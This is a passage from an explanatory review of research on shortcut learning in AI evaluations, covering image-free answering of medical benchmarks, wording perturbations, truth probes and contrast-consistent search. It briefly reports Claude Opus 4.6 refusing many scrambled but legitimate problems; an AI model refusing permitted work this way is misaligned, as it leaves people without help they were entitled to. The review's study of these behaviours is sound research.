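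| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |
| Random guessing | – | 20.0% |

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. This is arguably the best behaviour in the table, since a doctor without the scan should not diagnose from it. But a test that counts only correct answers gives a refusal the same score as a wrong diagnosis, so training a model to do well on this measure would teach it to guess.

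Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when they told it the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when they left out the image without saying so. They suggest that the model became more conservative and stopped using some hidden patterns in the questions, though they did not examine its internals. Developers often ask models to guess in this way to find questions that do not need an image. The lower accuracy means that this method will miss some of them.

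### Clues in the questions and answers

Without the image, any accuracy above chance must come from the text or from something the model learned earlier. The model may have memorized some of the questions, since many are on the public internet and could have been in its training data. Adding the test's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned something about particular tests.

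Patterns in a question set can be enough for a model to answer questions about images correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. The model was older than the question set, so its earlier training was unlikely to have included the questions. On a held-out test, it outscored all the large models that had the images and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

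The wrong options can also help a model identify the right one. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options in their 175 questions with unrelated ones from other questions. When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the score expected from guessing. The questions had so little text that the model had apparently been relying on the original set of options. Shuffling the original options without replacing any reduced its score to 32.0%.

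In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced some of these clues individually. They collected 7,706 medical questions with images from six sources and gave 13 set-ups of open models different parts of each question. The first column of results shows the average scores. Random guessing would score about 22%.

| Input | All 7,706 questions | 1,000-question subset |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
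| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

The correct option is often longer than the others, perhaps because question writers have to make it precise. To test whether models exploit this, the researchers edited 306 questions so that at least one wrong option became longer than the correct one, which they left unchanged. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This shift toward the lengthened options is better evidence than the fall in accuracy alone, because edits that only made the questions harder should have spread the extra errors more evenly.

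The effect varied between models. A small version of Qwen3.5 had the largest drop, 10.7 points. GPT-5.4, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison, lost 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Two other edits also reduced average accuracy. Rewriting wrong options that contained words such as "always" or "only" lowered it by 3.50 points, and removing distinctive wording about places or directions lowered it by 4.77.

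Some clues were marks in the images themselves, such as arrows and circles that a previous reader had drawn. When Wang and colleagues erased these marks from 200 images, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 3.55 points. Some other models' explanations often referred to the marks, but erasing them barely reduced those models' accuracy, so an explanation can refer to a clue that the answer does not depend on.

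The researchers then built MedQA-MM, a subset of 1,000 questions, and tried to remove shortcuts by repairing or excluding faulty questions. Models scored 5.21% on it from the text and 12.33% from the options alone. Both scores are below chance, which uninformative text alone would not explain. The text may have pointed towards wrong options, or models may have declined to answer. The selection of questions probably also lowered the scores, because the researchers chose them partly for their difficulty and for how much they seemed to depend on the image.

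With the complete question and the image, models scored only 26.59%, slightly less than with the image and options alone. The questions were also harder, and some were faulty, so this score does not show the models' true ability without shortcuts. In a sample of 70 errors, the researchers attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data, 21 to failures of reasoning, and 15 to failures to understand the image. They call the subset "shortcut-mitigated" and do not claim that it is free of shortcuts.

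A test using brain scans shows why low scores need a human comparison. For *NeuroQA*, Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) wrote almost 57,000 questions about MRI scans and removed the most obvious clues, for instance by balancing "yes" and "no" answers and spreading the correct options evenly over the four positions. Accuracy from the text alone fell from over 80% to 44.6%, compared with 39.5% for guessing. On the public test questions, the best vision-language model scored 47.5%, below the 49.4% from always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

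The test shows that a model performed no better than a text shortcut, but this may be largely because the questions often require information that nobody can see in the scans. Two clinicians who examined the scans for 100 of the questions scored 46.7% and 51.1%. Many of the correct answers came from computer measurements of brain volume or from clinical records, which a person cannot read off the picture. The result therefore does not prove that the models gained nothing from the scans.

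### When the image is present

If a model succeeds at a task without the image, a shortcut is available, but this doesn't show that the model uses the shortcut when it has the image. Similarly, a student who could guess an exam answer from the question's wording may still use the diagram to answer it.

Total accuracy reveals little about how often a model uses the image. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the open models answered 62.6% of the questions correctly with the image and 54.0% without it, so the image must have turned a wrong answer into a right one for at least 8.7% of the questions. For the other correct answers, the model might have used the image, the text or both. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

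Changing the image is more informative than removing it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues kept the text but replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original pictures to 51.7% with the new ones. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on learned associations between certain pictures and answers, but they acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

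The same numbers are strong evidence that GPT-5 uses the image. A model that ignored it would give the same answers before and after the swap. If GPT-5 had done so, at most 16.7% of its answers could have matched the new pictures, because 83.3% had matched the old ones. In fact 51.7% matched the new pictures, so the model must have changed many of its answers because of the picture. The experiment with unrelated options supports this. Replacing all four wrong options raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9% when the image was present, but reduced the model to guessing when it was absent.

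Another approach keeps only the questions that models did not answer correctly from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues removed every question from three of their tests that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 76.0% on the full MMMU-Pro test to 67.1% on the remaining questions. On a test about microscope images, it fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

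The same model apparently got a lot from the images in one test and very little from those in the other. The second result is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, possibly because the text kept leading the model to wrong answers even when the picture was there. But the selection exaggerates the drop, because removing every question that any of three models got right, even by luck, tends to leave the hardest ones.

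None of these experiments can show whether the model used the image for one particular answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the activations of two open models while the image was present. They asked each question with and without the image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "non-mirage-like". They then trained probes on the activations to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

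A probe could easily take a shortcut, such as recognising topics that tend to produce one label. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question several times and looked for pairs with the same image and the same meaning but different labels. Linear probes trained on these pairs were 57% to 75% accurate using each layer's main activations, and up to 81% accurate elsewhere in the network. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answers was 45% to 67% accurate, and did worse than the corresponding probes. The behaviour does seem to leave some internal trace beyond the choice of words, although it is often faint.

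Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 98% in one setting. This is less impressive than it sounds because the labels came from comparing the model's answers with and without the image, so the probe's input already contained much of what determined the label.

The labels also limit what any of the probes can show. A model may give the same answer twice because it ignored the picture or because the picture confirmed what the question suggested. If the wording hints at pneumonia and the X-ray does show pneumonia, a model that examined the X-ray carefully could still be labeled "mirage-like". Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the label as a proxy and their evidence as correlational.

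The researchers also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the wording of the question. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on a set of radiology questions whose text gave little help. For one of the models, the wording of these questions made the correct answer less likely, on average, than the bare prompt "What is the answer?" did, while on the two other tests the wording made it more likely. If there are two kinds, rewriting the questions would address only the first. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the model's activations to see whether its answers change.

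Everyday photographs make it easier to see how a surface feature affects an answer when the model does have the image. An umbrella can lead a model to say that it is raining in a sunny picture, and ski poles can lead it to mistake a walker for a skier. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* collected 124 such patterns, starting from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature. For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse when the feature was present.

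On the original photographs, all 15 models scored below 40.7%, the score expected from guessing. The best reached 37.9%, and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. GPT-4o's score was bound to be low because the questions came from its own mistakes, and other models may well share its weaknesses. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. On those with the misleading feature, o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

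Warning the models helped somewhat. When the team asked GPT-4o to describe any misleading features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 25.0%. The warning lowered its score on ordinary questions by about two points. Even with the warning, GPT-4o did barely better than guessing on the misleading questions.

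## Text tests: varying wording and meaning separately

Text tests change either the wording or the meaning of a sentence and keep the other as constant as possible. They work this way because a sentence's meaning, unlike the lungs in an X-ray, can't be blacked out while its words stay in place.

A model trained only on "larger than" sentences, such as the true statement "Seven is larger than five", could learn the shortcut of judging a statement true when the bigger number comes first.

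| New statement | What changed | Right answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Five is smaller than seven" | The wording | True | False |
| "Seven is smaller than five" | The meaning | False | True |

A model that used only meaning would keep its answer when only the wording changes and reverse it when only the meaning is reversed, but a model that relies on the shortcut does the opposite.

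*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a real case of this. It compares Marks and Tegmark's 2023 truth probes with a classifier that used only each statement's wording. After training on "larger than" sentences, the wording-only classifier scored 0.00 on "smaller than" sentences, where guessing would give 0.5. The published probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, close to the wording-only score, and the one for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. Probes trained on both kinds of sentence scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, where wording alone gave 0.49. Adding the second kind of sentence presumably helped by supplying counterexamples to the shortcut of relying on wording.

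### Grammar as a clue to the answer

Models can also use grammar as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training text. If questions about countries usually have the same template as "Where is Paris located?", a model can learn to treat that template as a sign that the answer is a country. In their opening example, a model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern but no sensible meaning.

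To show that models can learn such a link, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own template. For example, facts about countries followed the pattern "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples, then tested it on the original sentences and four altered versions. For each version, they also applied the template of another type of fact, such as musical or literary genres, to a country. The following results are for the largest of the three models, which has 13 billion parameters.

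| Version of the sentence | Accuracy with usual template | Accuracy with borrowed template |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, although antonyms should have changed its answers if it relied on meaning. Simply remembering that Paris goes with France could explain this result, but not why accuracy fell by 37 points or more in the first three rows with the borrowed template. Larger models did better with paraphrases of the usual template (53%, 75% and 84% for the three sizes), but not with borrowed templates.

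Grammar was unusually useful in this experiment because the sentences indicated only that two things were associated, not how. The template was often the best available clue to which association the researchers wanted. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to follow grammar over words, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces this.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in existing models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training examples built from fixed templates. The tasks included judging whether a short text was positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another. They counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not. The table shows accuracy after they replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

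| Model | Sentiment: familiar | Sentiment: unfamiliar | Inference: familiar | Inference: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

Shaib and colleagues describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because OLMo 2 was the only model they could confirm had trained on these tasks. They attribute Llama 4's steady scores to memorisation. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

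The way the templates were sorted also builds some of the drop into the method, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a synonym of it, whatever the cause. The drop does show that answers depended on the template, but a link between grammar and subject is only one possible reason. GPT-4o scored 89% on the inference task when random words replaced the familiar instructions, twice its score with synonyms. A model that used only meaning should have done better with the synonyms, and one that used only grammar should have done equally well with both.

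*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested reasoning models on nested sentences that had the same structure but described either plausible or implausible events. On hard questions about sentences at the sixth level of complexity, extended reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. On easy questions, it raised accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones, so Claude relied less on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more on the plausible sentences.

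### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

The other design keeps the meaning and makes the wording less familiar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether models' activations for true and false statements stay distinguishable. They studied ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets of statements or question-answer pairs.

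They added typos and stray punctuation to the text, translated it into French and Spanish, and rearranged it into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements, which reverses their meaning, and swapped the true and false labels to match.

Their measure of unfamiliarity was *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, meaning a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

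perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

If a model assigns probabilities of ½ and ⅛ to the two tokens of a text, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Familiar text has low perplexity. OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could check this, and they found that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

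The study tested three ways of separating true statements from false ones. Two were probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers when prompted to say whether a statement is true. On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUROCs fell as the text became less familiar.

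Haller and colleagues compared the declines by fitting a line to AUROC against perplexity, where a more negative slope means a faster decline. With the small-network probe and Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −0.43 for the simple statements, −0.77 for OpenBookQA, which often requires some reasoning, and −1.76 for MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from history to engineering.

The probe's AUROC also fell on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, so gaps in the model's knowledge probably don't fully explain the decline. AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53. P(True) gave a similar result. A correct answer in a standard test is therefore weak evidence that the model would recognise the same fact in less familiar wording. The direction of these slopes deserves more weight than their exact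 values, because −0.53 is much shallower than the earlier −1.76, apparently for the same model, questions and kind of probe.

Larger models were not clearly more robust. With the small-network probe, Llama 3.1 70B declined fastest (−1.53), while Gemma 3 4B hardly declined (−0.07). P(True) was slightly more robust in larger models. More familiar subjects were not consistently more robust either. Some history questions had familiar wording but declined steeply, whereas electrical engineering questions started out less familiar and remained robust. Longer sentences may explain part of the difference.

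Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda's word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation. Negation affected neither AUROC nor perplexity for the small-network probe.

Haller and colleagues also trained and tested each new probe on the altered text, so a low AUROC cannot just mean that an old probe failed to transfer. The probes used only the last token's activations, so a low AUROC could still mean that they missed information held elsewhere. Heavy typos may also have removed information that even a person would need. The researchers acknowledge that some changes, such as the punctuation noise, are unlikely in normal use.

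Typos affect answers as well as probes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten in four sets of questions. Replacing one letter in each of those words with its neighbour on the keyboard lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapping two adjacent letters lowered it to 56.9%. Adding filler such as "um" left accuracy at 84.0%. Typos break a word into unusual tokens, while filler leaves the original tokens intact, so changes to the words that carry the content matter more than the amount of extra text.

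For GPT-5.4, keyboard typos reduced average accuracy on the four sets from 90.8% to 81.5% without extended reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Much of the harm in arithmetic came from typos in numbers, though, and a typo that turns 42 into 24 changes the problem as well as the wording.

### Evidence that stronger models represent truth more consistently

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained probes on plain statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventors, then tested the probes on negated statements about the same facts. They used four kinds of probe, all trained with labels, unlike contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels.

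The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B. They worked on four topics for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five for Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference. The researchers infer that the earlier failures came mainly from the models, not the probes.

They also checked whether the probes alone could produce the result. On Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, the four probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 for statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. *How High Is 0.6?* supports them on this point, because wording alone predicted truth only about as well as guessing on most of the related sets of statements it examined.

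Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to quite different material. For Llama 3.1 8B, they worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", MMLU questions, and short trivia answers. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU. Giving wrong answers in three of the five examples before the question made almost no difference.

Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's trivia answers. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and filtering raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

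The researchers also caution that such probes may detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. They also did not test whether the models use this information when answering.

### Why the two studies disagree

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was the most consistent model in Bao and colleagues' study and the least robust in Haller and colleagues' main comparison. Both results can be right because the studies used different tests.

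Bao and colleagues changed the logic or format of clean, ordinary sentences, while Haller and colleagues mostly made the text look strange. Both studies tested negation, and their results largely agree, since Haller and colleagues found that it did not hurt the performance of a newly trained probe. A model could represent truth in much the same way for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" but lose the distinction between true and false when half the words contain typos.

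The studies also defined success differently. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so they would record a success if a probe fell from 0.98 to 0.75, while Haller and colleagues would record a steep decline.

The strangeness of the text is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the retraining of the probes. Separating true from false statements in altered text should be easier for a probe trained on that text than for one trained on other text. Yet Haller and colleagues, who trained new probes, reported the worse results.

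The choice of layer can also matter. Poulis and colleagues found that the probes ranked negated sentences backwards in early layers but ranked them well in middle layers. A researcher who studied only the early layers would have concluded that the model had no consistent representation of truth.

Results also depend on how much the wording changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for a correctness probe on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only added opening phrases such as "To be precise" and left the answer itself intact. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), researchers reworded the questions by substituting words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The AUROC of an honesty probe for models fine-tuned on wrong answers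 then fell from almost perfect to between 0.52 and 0.59.

The variety of a probe's training data matters too. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on one set of questions, and its accuracy fell from 82% on that set to 54% on eight others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%, even with an average of ten examples from each dataset. Narrow training data had apparently let the first probe use features specific to one dataset.

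### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic

Another way to change the wording without changing what the question asks is to add an irrelevant clause. In one standard school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If we add that five of the eggs are smaller than average, the answer is still $18, but a model that uses every number it is given might subtract five more and answer $8.

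*GSM-SEM* (2026) describes an early test of this kind from 2023, in which Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school problems and often confused the models of the time. In the better-known version, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

That conclusion now looks too broad. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also reported lower scores when they changed only the names and numbers in problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test with 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, which explained the change in four of those eight. The re-evaluation did not cover irrelevant clauses, so it does not address the most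 dramatic result.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the irrelevant-clause test, whose original data were never released. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.0% of the ordinary problems when it reasoned step by step. Adding an irrelevant clause that seemed to matter reduced accuracy to 78.0%. A neutral clause with the same numbers reduced it to 89.8%, and a neutral clause without numbers reduced it only to 94.1%. Extra length therefore had little effect, and the drop came mostly from numbers in a context that suggested using them.

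Qu and Gomes also traced where the errors arose. When the model got a problem wrong, they replaced its activations for the problem text with those from the version with a neutral clause. Doing this before about layer 22 of 80 restored the correct answer's probability, but by layer 36 it had little effect. Other experiments suggested that the model chooses its arithmetic operations between these layers.

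Doubling the output of 134 components in that range corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere. The model evidently had a working procedure for many of the problems it had failed, but the irrelevant clause disrupted one step of it.

Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 resist distraction better than standard models, but not uniformly. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant quantities to problems in Bangla. Standard models lost up to 41 percentage points of accuracy, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 and used about five times as many tokens.

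In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added misleading material that resembled the question. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 76.0% to 41.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also fell from 70.2% to 35.2% on a set of general reasoning problems. A model's resistance to distraction in mathematics is thus a poor predictor of its resistance elsewhere.

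Newer commercial models have the strongest results. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions with unnecessary steps added or necessary ones left out, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered 98% to 100% of the problems correctly. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing in the text of a second problem. On average, scores fell by about 3% for GPT-5.4, about 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for open reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts.

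GPT-5.4 lost only a little here, compared with 15 points to ordinary typos when reasoning, perhaps because these changes were easier to undo. Golikov and colleagues made every change exactly reversible and told the models how to reverse it. In the typo test, nobody told GPT-5.4 which letters were wrong, and some of the original words or numbers may have been impossible to recover.

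## Looking for truth inside a model and finding a more prominent feature

Researchers trained most of the truth probes described so far on statements that people had labeled true or false. This works only when people know the answers. For harder questions, some researchers hoped to find what the model represents as true without using labels.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) explains why it could help to look for truth inside a model instead of relying on its output. A model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. But knowing whether a statement is true helps to predict a lot of text, so a model may represent truth internally even when its output is false. If truth also has a logical property that few other features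 share, a program could search the model's activations for that property without being given the answers. Methods that try to get accurate answers from a model without labels are called *unsupervised elicitation*.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues chose the property that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these texts x⁺ and x⁻. One is true and the other false, but CCS has no labels showing which is which. The researchers run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last token of each.

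The most obvious difference between the two groups of texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This step is called *normalisation*.

A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Without labels to train on, it minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

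[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures *consistency* and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by assigning 0.5 to every input, so the second term measures *confidence* and is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
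| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). An average above 0.5 counts as "yes".

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so a probe that is right about every question scores the same as one that is wrong about every question. Someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, although they also described a way to decide without labels in principle. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output from language models, still includes CCS and uses labels for this one decision.

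Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

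Truth also seemed easy to find. CCS sometimes worked after training on a single pair. Another method, *principal component analysis* (PCA), finds the direction along which data vary most. It reached 70.1% accuracy when applied to the differences between the paired activations, without a consistency rule. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature in these models. This would explain why CCS worked, but it leaves open what CCS would find if another feature were more salient.

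### Every yes-or-no feature satisfies the rule

The case for CCS assumes that few features other than truth satisfy its rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not guarantee this. Their Theorem 1 concerns any feature h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. For example, h could be 1 if the question begins with "What" and 0 if it begins with "Why". The theorem states that a probe with

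p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

has a loss of zero and gives h as its answer to every question.

The proof only requires substituting these values into the loss. The consistency term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0. The confidence term becomes min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. Each set has a probe with zero loss, but only one set is entirely correct.

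A second theorem extends the result to probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1, as real ones do. Given any probe, one can replace p with 1 − p on both texts of any chosen pairs. This reverses the answers to those questions without changing the loss. (The proof uses a symmetrical confidence term, because the original one favours low outputs. A probe that had to give the same output for everything would have the lowest loss at 0.4.)

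The theorems do not show which probe training will find. They allow a probe to be any function of the text, but CCS uses a linear probe, which can only detect features that the activations represent linearly. A model may well not represent an arbitrary division of the questions in this way. Which of the linearly represented features the probe finds also depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. The theorems therefore remove the logical argument for CCS, but CCS could still work in practice if training usually found a probe that tracks truth.

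### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the text to see what training finds. They tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, one fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used CCS, PCA and *k-means*, which sorts the activations into two clusters.

In the first experiment, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half. With Chinchilla, the methods judged the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means mostly identified the added word instead. The CCS results depended on the probe's random starting weights. Of 50 probes that differed only in those weights, many identified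 the word with 100% accuracy.

The CCS probes that find a word such as "Banana" must respond to a combination of the label and the word, because the word appears in both halves of a pair. A probe that gave p = 1 to every text ending in "Banana" would give it to both halves, and the loss on those pairs would be 2.

| | Label "positive" | Label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Banana" | p near 1 | p near 0 |
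| Ends in "Shed" | p near 0 | p near 1 |

Normalisation removes the average difference between the two columns, but here the columns have the same average, so the pattern remains. In the comments on a forum post where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues discuss the work, a team member says that plots of the activations, which are not in the paper, showed models representing such combinations. Another commenter doubted that models do this in general. Truth has the same structure as these combinations, since the label "positive" is true of a good review and false of a bad one. So it is hard to see how further normalisation could remove the distracting words without also removing truth.

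The results varied by model and task. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the correct answers in Chinchilla. The instruction-tuned T5 was generally less affected by the added word, although some CCS probes still found it.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, while the researchers used five for the instruction-tuned T5.

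Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether two words matched, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each text contained the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's opinion and once as the label. On either explanation, the probes did not follow the review. Expressing Alice's opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", could test whether the probes relied on matching words.

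The third experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism, and answered correctly otherwise. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but did relatively well on other topics. However, PCA and k-means stayed accurate, and neither version of T5 showed the same effect.

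The evidence that these methods can pick up someone else's beliefs is weaker than the evidence that they pick up words. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues also looked for mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but mostly found inconsistent probes with low accuracy. All but one of them still thought their hypothesis was about 90–95% likely to be correct, and the other put it at 75%. They argue that a model needs to represent many people's beliefs to predict what those people write, and that each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth. If so, there could be too many candidate features to check one by one.

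The researchers also tested prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, without adding any distracting feature. An instruction to interpret the questions literally and avoid common myths improved the results for Chinchilla, especially with PCA and k-means, whether or not the prompt attributed it to a professor. The differences were less systematic in the other models.

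Farquhar and colleagues see this as a defect, because the truth of an answer does not depend on the instruction. But Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS requires a model to be actively evaluating whether the text is true, and the instruction may have made Chinchilla do this. That would explain the improvement, though a researcher without labels would still not know which prompt to use.

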